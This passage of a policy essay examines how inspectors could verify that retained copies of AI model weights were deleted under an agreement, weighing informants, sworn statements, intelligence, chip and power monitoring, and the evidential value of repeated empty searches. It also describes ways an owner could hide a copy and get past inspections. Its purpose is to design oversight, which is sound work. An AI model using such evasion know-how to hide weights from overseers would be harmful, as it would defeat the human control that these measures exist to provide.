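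No one has built the device yet, and the scheme assumes that copies can leave the building only over the network. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring to others. Network records would not show an engineer carrying out a copy on a drive, so guards and searches at the door have to cover that route.

### People who know

Employees may know about copies that no machine recorded. Baker and colleagues propose a programme in which employees could see some of their employer's claims in confidence and report false ones to inspectors. Staff would meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for the employer to cut off contact. Anonymous reporting and payments would encourage staff to come forward. In interviews, inspectors would look for contradictions between employees' accounts.

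Large projects are hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues found that developers listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If each person who knew of a violation had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is 92% when 50 people know and 10% when two do.

Studies disagree about how useful informants would be. Scher and Thiergart call whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective", citing strong precedent. Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Scher and Thiergart's confidence seems reasonable for a hidden training run with hundreds of staff. But one or two people can copy a file to a drive, so the doubts are more convincing in that case, especially if the state picks those people and keeps them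 under surveillance.

A single well-placed person can still expose years of concealment. UN inspectors had been searching Iraq for banned weapons programmes since its defeat in the Gulf War in 1991. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run those programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq's government expected him to talk, so it took the inspectors to his chicken farm near Baghdad, where boxes held more than half a million pages of documents, along with microfilm and computer disks. The government blamed Kamel for hiding them.

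The inspectors had not found the farm in four years, despite a Security Council mandate and far wider access than a state is likely to accept in an agreement on AI. A terabyte drive would have been much easier to hide than the boxes.

### Sworn statements

Regulators sometimes accept a company's sworn statement that it has deleted a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models that they built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 it gave Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained face-recognition software on its users' pictures, 90 days to delete the resulting models and algorithms. Everalbum then had to confirm the deletion in writing, under penalty of perjury.

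In 2022 the diet company WW had to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children. The 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the company to tell outside firms to delete what they had made from its customers' images. The FTC can demand further sworn reports and records, and its staff can interview employees who agree to it. None of the three orders requires a technical test to show that the models are gone.

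The Everalbum order covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data, so the company could not keep a version whose weights it had rounded or trained further.

An oath gives a little evidence about earlier copies, while a memory test gives none. Suppose an honest company always signs, and one in ten of the companies that kept a copy refuses to risk perjury. A signature then lowers the probability that a company kept a copy from 20% to about 18%. The effect would be larger if prosecution were likely. Between rival states it almost disappears, because an engineer whose government ordered the lie has no reason to fear that government's courts.

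### Intelligence from outside

National intelligence agencies can look for copies without the owner's help by recruiting insiders, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. States with weak agencies might rely on a stronger state's agency, but its findings are hard to check if it won't reveal its sources.

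Western agencies had a good view of Libya's dealings with the Khan network, Kelley writes, yet everyone was surprised to learn that Libya had also received drawings and instructions for a nuclear device. This kind of evidence is thinner for drawings, which fit in a bag, than for enrichment equipment, which has to come from factories and travel by ship.

A copy of a model's weights is harder to find in storage than in use. A drive in a drawer draws no power, gives off no heat and needs no staff. Running the model requires AI chips, electricity and cooling, and people to buy and maintain the equipment. Baker and colleagues make the same contrast when they argue for checking computing power, since stored data takes up so little space.

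A running copy is easier to detect when it uses more chips. Baker and colleagues' methods are meant for thousands of chips working for months. An eight-GPU server draws about 10 kW, so 4,000 GPUs draw about 5 MW, which inspectors might notice in power bills or infrared satellite images. A single server draws only about as much power as three or four household ovens. But Cankaya and colleagues cite DeepSeek's report that an eight-GPU server produced about 14,800 tokens per second with one of its models, enough for nearly 3,000 people reading five tokens a second.

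For this reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips. They argue that secret data centres may be hard to detect, but only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors can watch the supply. They would count existing chips, install cameras and follow new chips from the factory. Where training can be spread over many sites, they think even fairly small data centres may need monitoring. Baker and colleagues agree that satellites and site inspections could miss a well-hidden data centre, so they also count on chip records, informants and intelligence.

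The studies also differ on how soon verification could work. Scher and Thiergart believe states could check many kinds of agreement even at short notice, if they allowed inspectors enough access. Baker and colleagues expect that states could become confident in time, but warn that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Neither group promises that verification would find a stored file.

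If the inspectors can't find a stored copy, they can still make it risky to use. If running a hidden copy carries a 20% chance of discovery each year, the inspectors have a 67% chance of finding it within five years. The chance of discovering an unused copy stays near zero, but the owner gains little from it except the option of using it later, perhaps in a crisis that ends the agreement anyway.

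### What it means to find nothing

In most cases the inspectors will find nothing, and they then have to decide how reassured to be. Take the 20% suspicion from the previous section that an owner has kept a copy, which no memory test could change. Suppose a search finds an existing copy 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Of every 100 owners under this suspicion, 20 have a copy, and the search misses 8 of those. The 80 without a copy also pass, so a search that finds nothing lowers the suspicion from 20% to 8 out of 88, or about 9%.

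A second search with the same detection rate misses 40% of those 8, which leaves 3.2 out of 83.2, or about 4%. This assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that the second search is no more likely to miss a copy because the first one did.

Some copies are hidden better than others. An owner who kept the drive out of the custody record probably also bought it with cash, kept it off the network and told very few people. Suppose half of the owners with a copy are careless and half are careful, and a search catches 95% of the careless ones but only 25% of the careful ones. The first search catches 60% of owners on average, but nearly all the owners it misses are careful, so later searches mostly fail.

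| Searches that found nothing | Suspicion if searches are independent | Suspicion if some owners are careful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 3.8% |

In this example, four searches are worth no more than two independent ones. Searches that share a weak point are worth even less. If the owner supplied both the purchase records and the transfer logs, one forger could have altered both, and checking the second might add almost nothing. Inspectors gain more by combining sources that an owner would have to defeat in different ways, such as traffic fingerprints, an informant and a foreign intelligence service.

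Searches also raise false alarms, often over lost drives. If 60% of owners with a secret copy and 30% of honest owners can't account for some drive, a missing drive raises the probability that the owner has a secret copy from 20% to 33%. That justifies further investigation, which can clear the owner, as it did in the case of South Africa's uranium discrepancy. Baker and colleagues suggest responding gradually to unclear findings, starting with requests for clarification and moving on to closer inspections, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties.

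The 60% is an assumption. The inspectors could estimate the real rate with an exercise in which a team hides dummy files at a cooperative company and the searchers try to find them. A state with years to prepare would probably hide its copy better than the team, so the measured rate would be too high.

Rivals may also start with different levels of suspicion. After two independent searches find nothing, a state that began with a 20% suspicion of a hidden copy is down to about 4%, while one that began at 80% is still at 39%. One lesson Kelley draws from past inspections is that some may not accept even a successful disarmament. By 2003 Iraq was cooperating extensively, and the IAEA had thoroughly documented that the country had no nuclear programme left, but the United States and its allies still invaded.
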